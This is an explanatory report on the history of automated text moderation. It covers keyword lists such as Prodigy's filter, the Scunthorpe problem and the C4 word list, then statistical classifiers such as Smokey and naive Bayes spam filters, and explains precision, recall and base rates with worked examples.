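# The history of automated text moderation, from keyword filters to neural toxicity classifiers and language models

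## What automated text moderation does and how its mistakes are counted

Automated text moderation is the use of software to decide whether a message is abusive, hateful or otherwise unwanted, and what to do with it. Social networks, streaming sites and newspapers' comment sections rely on it because their users write far more than human moderators can read. The unwanted text is usually called "toxic", a term that covers rude, abusive and hateful messages, though its definition varies between systems. A common definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit opened in 2017. According to its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

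Cunningham (2023) divides the technology into five phases in *The History of Automated Text Moderation*. Keyword lists came first, followed by simple classifiers that learn from labelled messages which words tend to appear in abuse (naive Bayes, one such statistical method, dates from 1961). Classifiers built on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, came in 2013–2018, and classifiers built on large pretrained neural networks came in 2018–2023. Since 2023, platforms have also been able to give a language model a written policy and ask whether a message breaks it.

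Many platforms still keep a keyword list for some sensitive terms, as Cunningham notes, and newer filters can behave somewhat like one. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the AutoMod filter on the streaming site Twitch, found profanity in nearly 73% of the harmless messages that AutoMod wrongly flagged in one test collection. That collection contains a lot of swearing, so the figure is only weak evidence that AutoMod behaves like a keyword list. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that its move to language models will take "the next few years".

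### From text to action

Nearly all of these systems work the same way. A detector checks a text and returns either a match, if the text contains something on a list, or a score, usually between 0 and 1. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, and the system acts on the result. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes the large platforms' commercial systems in similar terms, and separates hard actions, such as blocking and removal, from soft ones, such as flagging a post or making it less visible.

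Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes how one version of Coral, a commenting system for news sites, screened comments. The software sent each comment to Perspective API and compared the score with a threshold, 0.8 by default. If the score was higher, the commenter saw a warning and could rewrite the comment. A revised comment that scored below the threshold appeared as normal. One that still scored above it stayed off the page and went into a queue, where a moderator saw the score and accepted or rejected the comment.

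A match on a keyword list can trigger much the same actions. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* lists a warning ("are you sure you want to post this?"), a refusal to post the message, and a silent flag that sends it to a human moderator. A mistaken warning delays the user by a few seconds, while a mistaken refusal stops the comment from being posted at all.

The score predicts what share of people would find a comment toxic, though it is easy to misread as a measure of how nasty the comment is. Google's documentation for Perspective, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, says that "You are an idiot" may score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people are predicted to find it toxic. A mild insult that everybody recognises can therefore score higher than a vicious one that half the readers miss. The operator chooses the threshold at which a score leads to action. *An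 Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying in January 2025 that the company would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence" before a removal.

### Six test comments

This report compares the technologies on the same six short comments. The middle column gives the decision of a careful human who applies Perspective's definition and assumes the writer is addressing a stranger in a public discussion.

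| Comment | Careful human | What makes it a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | Flag | A plain insult |
| "You are not an idiot" | Leave up | The same insulting word, negated |
| "Your brain is a bowl of jello" | Flag | An insult made of harmless words |
| "I am a gay man" | Leave up | Names a social group without hostility |
| "I live in Scunthorpe" | Leave up | An English town whose name contains an obscene word |
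| "You are an 1d10t" | Flag | An insult with digits in place of letters |

The negated insult and the bowl of jello come from Cunningham, who uses them as examples that classifiers built on word vectors get wrong. The Scunthorpe comment is an example of a problem that Gorwa and colleagues also mention, in which a harmless word contains a profane one. "I am a gay man" is included because Google warns in its notes on Perspective, as copied in ModsysML's *Google*, that words such as "gay" sometimes raise the score.

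Context could change some of these verdicts, because friends call each other idiots and "You are not an idiot" can be sarcastic. The outcomes for the six comments below are deduced from how each detector works, except where a named source measured one.

### The two kinds of mistake

A false positive is an acceptable text that the system flags, such as "I live in Scunthorpe". A false negative is a text that breaks the rule but that the system misses, such as "You are an 1d10t". Evaluating these systems mostly means counting both kinds of error and choosing what to divide the counts by.

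Suppose a site has 1,000,000 comments, of which 1% are toxic, and its detector flags 90% of the toxic comments and 2% of the acceptable ones. The 1% is the base rate, the share of all texts that break the rule.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The 90% is the detector's recall, the share of rule-breaking texts that it flags. The 2% is its false positive rate, the share of acceptable texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the rule. Even with these rates, precision here is only 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%, so more than two-thirds of the flags are mistakes.

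The cause is arithmetic. Acceptable comments outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1, so a small slice of the first group is bigger than nearly all of the second. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which is about detecting fraudulent websites, gives the general relation, with $R$ for recall, $r$ for the base rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R \cdot r}{R \cdot r + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - r)}$$

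To reach 90% precision on this site without losing any recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a twentieth of its current rate. Overlooking the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel on it.

A further measure, F1, folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

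The F1 score in the example is 0.46. This measure is still in everyday use; *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on moderation with language models, reports it alongside precision and recall. A cautious detector with 90% precision and 31% recall would also score 0.46, but the site's users would have a very different experience, because it would miss most of the abuse and rarely flag acceptable posts. For this reason, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, advise regulators to look at precision and recall separately.

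### What the base rate does to a good detector

Real base rates vary by platform and by rule. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) had crowd workers label comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages. Personal attacks made up 0.9% of a random sample and 16.9% of a second sample, which was drawn from comments that users blocked for such attacks had posted around the time of the block. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated that 4.28% of comments in 97 popular Reddit communities broke widely shared norms in 2020–21. They also cite Facebook's figure for hate speech, which is roughly one in every 1,000 content views.

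The next table uses the same detector as the example, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and varies only the base rate.

| Setting | Base rate | Resulting precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Facebook, by views | 0.1% | 4% |
| Wikipedia discussion pages, random sample | 0.9% | 29% |
| Popular Reddit communities, 2020–21 | 4.28% | 67% |
| Wikipedia comments from around a block | 16.9% | 90% |
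| A test set that is half abusive | 50% | 98% |

In practice the two rates would also change, because the comments in these places differ in kind as well as proportion. Still, the last row is a good reason to check what a detector was tested on before trusting its precision. Balanced collections are common because a classifier needs plenty of abusive examples to learn from. Park and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on a balanced collection, then had people check the comments it flagged in live Reddit data instead of trusting its output.

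Wulczyn and colleagues set the threshold for their Wikipedia attack classifier at 0.425, where the numbers of false positives and false negatives were equal. Precision and recall were then both 0.63, and the false positive rate was 0.0034. The classifier flagged only about one acceptable comment in 300, but more than a third of its flags were wrong because attacks made up only around 1% of the traffic.

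### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The detector in the example gets 979,200 comments right out of a million, so it is 97.9% accurate. A detector that never flags anything would be more accurate, at 99%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same observation about rare events in general.

Wei and colleagues tested a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten words. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which human annotators had judged toxic. The filter caught a third of the toxic comments, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, less than a percentage point above the 94.1% that would have resulted from removing no comments.

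The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the term. Wei and colleagues argue that it should be read as precision and recall, because low precision interferes with lawful speech and low recall leaves people exposed to abuse. Three years later, in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) still describe the term as undefined.

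The same errors can seem common or rare depending on the denominator. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put its precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It said that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and that it had wrongly removed less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced. The second figure is close to a false positive rate, since nearly everything people post is acceptable, and it would look small under almost any system. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. These figures cover pictures and video as well as text. Even at 99% precision, a million removals would include about 10,000 wrongful ones, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

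### Where the numbers come from

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because experts only have to rejudge a random sample of the flagged texts. Recall is harder, because someone has to look for abuse among all the texts that weren't flagged, and the search takes longer when abuse is rarer. Wei and colleagues calculated how many randomly drawn comments people would have to read to estimate the rate of personal attacks in a Reddit community with a standard error of at most a fifth of that rate. They would need to read 1,401 comments for r/politics and 7,591 for r/legaladvice, where attacks are rarer. Using a classifier to help choose which comments to read reduced the second number to 5,027.

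Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, measured precision and recall for Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They judged 1,000 posts that carried a label for harmful content and agreed that 83.7% were unsafe, which is the precision. They then judged 1,000 posts drawn at random and found 27 unsafe ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22%. The recall figure is uncertain because it is based on only 27 posts. The precision sample gave nine labels equal weight, although "porn", where the auditors agreed with Bluesky every time, accounts for more than two thirds of all the labels in their data. Precision would probably be higher if the labels were weighted by actual volume.

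The result was much worse for written abuse. Bluesky's staff apply the label "rude" manually, mostly to replies, and the auditors agreed with 51% of those labels. The auditors read each reply without the surrounding conversation, and often noted that they needed more context to decide. Some of the disagreements counted as Bluesky's false positives may therefore be the auditors' mistakes.

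## Keyword lists and pattern matching

A keyword list is the oldest tool of automated moderation and the easiest to build. The operator lists the words users should not post, and a program checks every message against them. Online services were screening messages with software by the mid-1990s, and one of the first such filters was used as evidence in a lawsuit.

### Prodigy and the legal risk of filtering

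Prodigy, an American online service that opened in 1990, advertised itself as a network for families. By 1995 it had at least two million subscribers, who posted 60,000 messages a day on its bulletin boards. A program screened every message for offensive language, and contractors known as Board Leaders could delete messages that broke Prodigy's guidelines. The court papers don't describe how the program worked, though a word list is the most likely method for the time.

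In October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of criminal fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. The court had to decide whether Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, which is responsible for everything it prints, or a distributor, like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. CompuServe, a rival service with little control over what appeared on its network, had already won a similar case as a distributor.

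In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995) ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it had told the public it controlled its boards and had exercised that control through the screening program and the guidelines. The ruling left a service that filtered in a worse legal position than one that did nothing. The filter could hardly have prevented the libel. The opinion, reprinted in Computer underground Digest (1995), quotes the offending posts, and the quoted passages contain no swear words. One calls the firm a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired".

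Ain doubted that the ruling would lead services to give up moderation, since customers might pay extra for a controlled network, and noted that Congress might soon override it. Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned. In February 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of its users' posts and protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. American services could now run a filter without becoming liable for the posts it missed.

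### How a program matches words

The simplest filter, substring matching, converts a message to lower case and searches it for each listed string, even inside longer words. The list can be short, because "idiot" also catches "idiots", "idiotic" and "youidiot".

Matching strings inside longer words also causes the best-known failure of keyword lists. RISKS Digest (1996), an online newsletter about computer failures, reported that the online service AOL had rejected Doug Blackie's home town, Scunthorpe, when he tried to register, because the second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. After discussions with AOL staff, Blackie found that "Sconthorpe" worked. The newsletter's moderator recalled similar side effects from filters for "couples" and "xxx". Rob Kling, a computer scientist, questioned the decency of a service willing to "excise identities" for the sake of decency. Such errors are now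 called the Scunthorpe problem. They are especially visible when a filter replaces words instead of blocking messages. For example, a filter that changes "ass" to "butt" turns "classic" into "clbuttic".

The usual cure is to split the message at spaces and punctuation and compare whole words with the list. "Scunthorpe" then passes, but so does "idiots", unless the operator lists the plural as well. Programmers have several ways to recover the lost matches:

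- Stemming cuts the endings off words, so that "idiots" becomes "idiot".
- A regular expression is a pattern that stands for many spellings at once. The pattern `[i1]d[i1][o0]t` matches "idiot" with any of its vowels swapped for a similar-looking digit.
- Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and changes that turn one word into another. A filter can flag any word that lies close enough to a listed one.

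All of these make the filter match more text, so it also catches more acceptable words. Operators then add exceptions, which let some abuse through again.

| Refinement | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to lower case | Catches "IDIOT" | Confuses the surname "Gay" with the adjective |
| Match whole words only | Spares "Scunthorpe" | Misses "idiots" and "youidiot" |
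| Stemming | Catches "idiots" | Flags "pricked", as in a pricked finger |
| Ignore spaces | Catches "i d i o t" | Flags "as suspected" |
| Read digits as letters | Catches "1d10t" | Flags the room number 455 |
| Edit distance | Catches "idyot" | Flags "shirt" |
| List of exceptions | Spares "shirt" | Misses "shirt" when the writer means the profanity |

The "shirt" error occurred in a filter that Sood, Antin and Churchill built for *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* (2012). The filter first looked for listed words and then for similar spellings. It flagged a word if its edit distance from a profanity equalled the number of punctuation marks in the word, as with "@ss", or fell below a threshold that depended on the word's length. A trial run flagged "shirt" and "fitch", as well as the first names "mike" and "ash". The researchers therefore made the filter skip any word that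 appeared in an English dictionary or on a list of first names. It could still wrongly flag surnames and foreign words that appeared in neither.

Edit distance works best on lightly disguised words. "1d10t" differs from "idiot" in three of its five characters, so a filter would have to tolerate three changes to catch it. That filter would also match "pilot" and "joint", and would need the dictionary check to exempt them.

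Chinese is even harder to filter, because Chinese writers put no spaces between words. *Rephrasing Profanity in Chinese Text* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2017) describes 29 groups of rules that find profanity in posts from Taiwan and replace it with something milder. The character 幹 can mean "fuck", but it is also part of the ordinary word for a manager, so the system needs a list of words to leave alone. The vulgar phrase 三小, roughly "what the hell", also occurs inside 三小時, "three hours", so its rule applies only when the phrase follows a verb.

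In a test of 2,389 sentences, the system handled 85.56% of the cases correctly. One rule was correct only 56% of the time, largely because a hamburger restaurant has the vulgar expression in its name. The rule's accuracy would have been 94% if the program had recognised the restaurant. Newly invented spellings were another common source of error because nobody had yet added them to the rules.

### Recent cases

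Thirty years after Scunthorpe, companies still adapt their language to filters. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium renamed Shub-Niggurath, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, as Shub-Gorath. Girdwood (2026), in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins*, quotes the company's explanation, which mentions the Scunthorpe problem. Some players had said the old name could be hurtful, and it sometimes set off filters on the sites where Chaosium promotes its games. "Niggurath" shares only its first few letters with a racial slur, so those filters presumably search for a shortened form or allow near misses.

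Whole-word matching would not have prevented the mistakes made in March 2025, when the US Defense Department was removing material about diversity from its websites. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) reports that a database of images marked for deletion included pictures of people with the surname Gay and of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The database also included a photograph of biologists, apparently because its caption mentioned recording the gender of fish. An official confirmed to the American broadcaster NPR (Bowman, 2025) that the review had used search terms such as "gender" and "gay".

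This was a search of a government archive rather than moderation of users' posts, but the matching problem is the same. A human check was possible in principle, but Copp and colleagues found that the Marine Corps had only one civilian employee available for the work, who had identified an estimated 10,000 images or more. The department at first called reports about the Enola Gay "fake news". Two weeks later, according to MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025), at least two images of the aircraft were still missing.

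A news event can also suddenly give a harmless word a violent association. After Luigi Mangione became the suspect in the killing of a health-insurance executive, one of Reddit's moderation tools began to flag "Luigi" as potentially violent. WBUR's *Why Reddit users are prefacing memes featuring Nintendo's Luigi with 'Nothing Violent'* (2025) describes how people posting pictures of the video-game character began adding a disclaimer.

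### How well lists find profanity

Sood and colleagues also measured how well lists detect profanity. They took 6,500 random comments posted on a social news site between March and May 2010 and paid crowd workers to say whether each contained profanity, including disguised forms such as "@ss". At least three workers judged each comment. Dropping the 2.2% on which too few workers agreed left 6,354 comments, of which 9.4% were profane.

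They tested two lists, one that forum operators shared on phorum.com and one from noswearing.com, whose visitors contribute new slang. They compared these with a support vector machine, a type of classifier that learned from the labelled comments which words and word pairs tend to occur with profanity. In the table, "or" means a comment is flagged if any of the detectors flags it. The first row, for a filter that never flags anything, is calculated from the 9.4% figure.

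| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | – | 0 | – | 0.91 |
| phorum.com list | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| phorum.com list with stemming | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| noswearing.com list | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| noswearing.com list with stemming | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Both lists | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Both lists with stemming | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
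| noswearing.com list or edit distance | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Classifier | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Classifier, noswearing.com list or edit distance | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Classifier and (noswearing.com list or edit distance) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The lists are about 91% accurate, barely better than the 90.6% of a filter that flags nothing. Compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag removes an error and each wrong flag adds one, so a filter improves accuracy only if more than half of its flags are right, however much profanity it finds. With stemming, both lists have a precision of 0.49, just below that threshold.

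The weakness is clearer in recall, as the phorum.com list missed four-fifths of the profane comments. The noswearing.com list had much better recall, at 37%, because visitors had contributed to it, but combining the two lists added only two percentage points. Stemming added three points to the recall of either list. Edit distance did best, raising recall by five points and lowering precision by one, though it also used the dictionary and the list of names.

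The low precision is more surprising, because these lists compared whole words and so avoided the Scunthorpe problem. Every comment that the noswearing.com list flagged contained a listed word, but the crowd workers did not call 44% of these comments profane. The list's contributors and the workers must have disagreed about what counts as profanity. Such judgements depend on more than the word itself. In *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* (2026), the broadcasting regulator Ofcom describes a survey which found that British audiences mind discriminatory language more than swearing. An operator can give slurs a heavier weight than swear words, but a word's weight can't reflect the speaker's intent.

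The classifier's main advantage was precision. On its own it found no more profanity than the noswearing.com list with edit distance, but 84% of its flags were right. Together the two methods reached a recall of 64%, so they evidently caught different comments. Requiring both to flag a comment raised precision to 90% but lowered recall to 20%. Sood and colleagues suggest that a site that removes comments automatically would want the more precise combination, while a moderator who reads every flagged comment would prefer high recall, which none of their systems achieved.

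The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which was trained on the same site it was tested on, whereas the lists came from elsewhere. Sood and colleagues regard training on the same site as a strength, because it lets a community train a classifier on its own standards. The results for the lists are not unique to that site, since the ten-word filter that Wei and colleagues ran on news comments had similar precision and recall, although it targeted toxicity instead of profanity.

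### Why lists survive

Any computer can check every word of a comment against a keyword list in a tiny fraction of a second, and the operator needs no labelled examples. Sood and colleagues' classifier, by comparison, relied on 25,965 human judgements that took five days to collect. When a new slur or spam phrase starts to spread, a moderator can add it to the list within minutes. The moderator can also see exactly which entry caused a mistaken removal and delete it.

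These advantages matter most to volunteer moderators. Reddit's AutoModerator lets the moderators of each community set their own keywords and regular expressions, and many forum and chat programs have something similar. The Daily Dot reported that moderators of r/technology, a large Reddit community, had a bot remove posts containing certain words. One of them explained that the community had too few active moderators and that a post breaking the rules could reach the site's front page in less than an hour.

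Only the moderators could see their list of banned words. One user spent six or seven hours guessing at the words and checking which ones never turned up in searches. The moderator replied that the user's list wasn't "entirely correct", but had not supplied a corrected one when the article appeared. Hiding a list makes it harder to evade, but it also leaves people to guess why their posts have vanished.

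### The word list behind C4

Keyword lists have also shaped the text that language models learn from. Google trained T5, an influential language model, on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages. C4's makers started with an April 2019 copy of part of the web and removed every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

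*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that the list was previously used to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false positive there removes one suggestion, but in C4 it removes a whole page, and entries such as "sex" appear on many unobjectionable pages.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without this filter. The filter cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but removed 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained, as expected, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

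The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 that the researchers read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

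The filter also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in what the study calls Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are less certain than the page counts because a statistical model trained on tweets assigned each page to a dialect by its vocabulary, and it may have misclassified longer web pages. The gap is still very large, and one clear cause is that the list includes a reclaimed slur that Black speakers often use without hostility.

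Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web text for such collections, but later builders have kept them in altered forms. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus filtered by the words in each page's web address, with more weight for the more severe ones, and by a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains. A page whose text merely mentions a listed word can pass the address check. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that instead dropped whole websites when the share of pages with forbidden expressions exceeded a threshold. Its builders deliberately put recall ahead of precision, accepting that they would lose many harmless sites.

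### The six test comments

Suppose a list contains "idiot" and the obscenity in "Scunthorpe", but not "gay". The last column is for a filter that also reads digits as letters.

| Comment | Careful human | Substrings | Whole words | Whole words, digits read as letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "You are not an idiot" | Leave up | Flag | Flag | Flag |
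| "Your brain is a bowl of jello" | Flag | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |
| "I am a gay man" | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |
| "I live in Scunthorpe" | Leave up | Flag | Leave up | Leave up |
| "You are an 1d10t" | Flag | Leave up | Leave up | Flag |

With the refinements, the filter makes four correct decisions instead of two. Whether it flags "I am a gay man" depends entirely on whether the operator lists "gay". Operators may be tempted to list it because schoolchildren use it as an insult. If so, the filter would flag every gay user who says they are gay.

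The other two errors are much harder to fix. An exception for "not an idiot" would clear the second comment, but it would also clear "If you are not an idiot, nobody is". The jello insult contains no word worth banning, since a ban on "brain" or "jello" would mostly catch harmless comments about medicine or food. Plenty of real abuse also lacks an obvious word to ban. The designer of Smokey, an early program for recognising hostile messages, found that few of them contained profanity.

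## Statistical classifiers trained on labelled messages

Statistical classifiers replace the list of forbidden words with a program that learns from messages people have judged. *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) traces this approach to Smokey, which dates from 1997.

### Smokey

*Smokey* (Spertus, 1997) was an attempt to recognise abusive messages, then called "flames". Its 1,222 messages came from the feedback forms of three political websites, including NewtWatch, which criticised the American politician Newt Gingrich, and The Right Side of the Web, a conservative site. Four Microsoft employees read each message, and Spertus counted it as a flame if at least three of them called it one. By this standard, 7.5% of the messages were flames.

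A keyword filter for vulgar words would have caught only 12% of the flames, and more than a third of the messages it flagged wouldn't have been flames. Some writers swore about people the recipient also disliked. One message that called Gingrich an obscene name was friendly when sent to NewtWatch, but would have been a flame if sent to The Right Side of the Web.

Spertus wrote 47 rules by hand. A parser worked out the grammar of each sentence, and each rule then checked for one feature, such as "you" followed by a noun ("you bozos"), a short command ("Get lost!!!") or a word of thanks. Some rules depended on which words were near an insulting word. Of the sentences with an insulting word near "you", 74% came from flames, though there were only 19 such sentences. The figure was 20% when the insulting word was near none of the targets Spertus checked for.

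The rules turned each message into 47 numbers. C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, used these numbers and the human labels for 720 training messages to find which combinations indicated a flame. One combination was a stock phrase such as "get a life" together with another insulting word. Flames were so rare that Spertus first had to set aside messages with reliably friendly features. For example, "keep up the good work" appeared in 70 training messages, only one of which was a flame.

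On 460 new messages, Smokey caught 18 of the 28 flames (64%) and passed 422 of the 432 other messages (98%). It wrongly flagged the remaining ten, so its precision was also 64%. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy because Spertus left out messages on which the raters had disagreed. The test also included only 28 flames, which is a small sample.

Smokey missed a flame that read "G E T O V E R I T", with a space after every letter. It missed another that contained the insult "candy-brained cow clump", which matched none of the rules. Sarcastic praise triggered the rules for real praise. Innuendo was even harder to detect. For example, "Only cowards, cheats, thieves and liars hide behind pseudonyms" is a personal insult only if the recipient uses a pseudonym, and Smokey had no way to check whether the recipient did.

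Spertus also tried linear regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. It did very well on messages held back from the original 720 but found only 39% of the flames in the new ones. While studying the first set, Spertus had added any insulting adjective that the rules missed, so the features suited those messages better than later ones.

### Learning from spam

A person chose all of Smokey's features, and the program learned how to combine them. Researchers working on junk email let their programs choose most of the features too. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, published in 1998 by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, criticised Smokey for ignoring the full text of a message. It also objected to hand-written rules in general, because users must keep revising them as junk mail changes and because rules classify a message as junk or not without giving a degree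 of confidence.

Their own filter started with every word in a user's mail, plus some hand-picked phrases and details such as the sender's type of address, and kept the 500 features that best separated junk from legitimate mail. It then estimated the probability that each message was junk. Because losing a legitimate email is much worse than seeing an advertisement, the filter treated a message as junk only if that probability was above 99.9%.

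In a test on one week of a user's mail, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...". A moderation classifier can make the same mistake when a user quotes abuse to complain about it.

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending six months writing rules to filter spam before trying statistics. The rules worked well at first, as the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam, but the last few per cent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent mail. Graham then counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others. He found clues that few people would put on a list, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which indicated spam as strongly as any pornographic word. Words such as "tonight" and "apparently"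 counted in a message's favour, so an otherwise innocent email could mention sex and still get through.

The counts also helped filters catch some disguised words. A misspelled obscenity was stronger evidence of spam than the normal spelling, because innocent writers had no reason to use it. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) says that keyword filters had struggled with spellings such as "V1agra", and it dates a dramatic change in spam fighting to Graham's essay.

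Spam is easier to filter than abuse. Paul Graham found that spammers use a narrow range of language, and proposed that users train their own filters by pressing one button to delete spam and another to delete ordinary mail. In a comment section, people insult each other with the same words they use in ordinary arguments, and one filter usually has to work for everyone.

### How naive Bayes weighs words

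Both spam filters used forms of naive Bayes. The method treats a text as a bag of words, which means that it records which words occur and ignores their order. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, give the standard version. For each class, the program multiplies the share of training texts in that class by the probability of each word in the class, then picks the class with the larger product. Dividing the product for toxic comments by the product for acceptable ones gives the odds that a comment is toxic:

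$$\frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{words})}{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{words})} = \frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{acceptable})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{toxic})}{P(w_i \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. Each word $w_i$ multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the word is in toxic comments than in acceptable ones.

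Suppose people have labelled 1,000 comments and judged 100 of them toxic. The word "idiot" appears in 30 of the toxic comments (30%) and 9 of the other 900 (1%), a likelihood ratio of 30. The prior odds that a comment is toxic are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 30 gives odds of 30 to 9, so a comment containing "idiot" has a probability of about 77% of being toxic.

For the single word "idiot", the formula just reproduces the share of comments containing it that are toxic, 30 out of 39. It becomes useful when a comment contains several informative words, since the training data may contain no other comment with the same combination. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios themselves. "Idiot" then has a weight of 3.4, the natural logarithm of 30, and the prior odds contribute −2.2. The total of 1.2 is above zero, so the comment is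 more likely toxic than not.

If the word "Doreen" had occurred only in acceptable training comments, its estimated probability in toxic ones would be zero, and the program would give "Doreen, you are an idiot" no chance of being toxic. Programs avoid this by adding one to every word count. They usually ignore words that never occurred in the training data, so an insult with a new spelling can escape detection.

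### Why "not an idiot" looks like an insult

A bag of words does not record which words "not" modifies. Suppose "not" occurs in 20% of the toxic comments and 25% of the acceptable ones, giving it a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If the remaining words are equally common in both groups, "You are not an idiot" has odds of 24 to 9 of being toxic, or a probability of 73%, compared with 77% for "You are an idiot". To bring the negated comment below 50%, "not" would need a ratio under 0.3, which would also lower the score of every insult containing it.

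A common remedy, described by Jurafsky and Martin, is to attach a marker to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark. "You are not an idiot" becomes "You are not NOT_an NOT_idiot". The program can then learn a separate weight for "NOT_idiot", but only if the training data contains enough examples of it. Few of the 39 comments with "idiot" are likely to include a negation, and some that do will be insults such as "Don't be an idiot".

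A classifier can also use n-grams, runs of consecutive words, as features. Word pairs don't help much with a phrase like "not an idiot", because the pair "an idiot" is still a strong sign of an insult. The full three-word run would help, but it is much rarer than "idiot", so the classifier would need many more labelled comments to learn its weight.

### Overconfidence and better ways to set the weights

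Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently within each class, but real words cluster together. In Graham's collection, an email containing "sex" had a 97% probability of being spam and one containing "sexy" had a 99% probability, and the formula gave 99.97% for an email with both. A writer who uses one of these words is likely to use the other, so the second adds less evidence than the formula assumes. This double counting can make the result badly overconfident, even though Graham preferred probabilities to the arbitrary points that other filters awarded because a probability has a clear meaning. Sahami and colleagues doubted that naive Bayes gave accurate probabilities, but found their 99.9% threshold reasonable after checking the values it produced.

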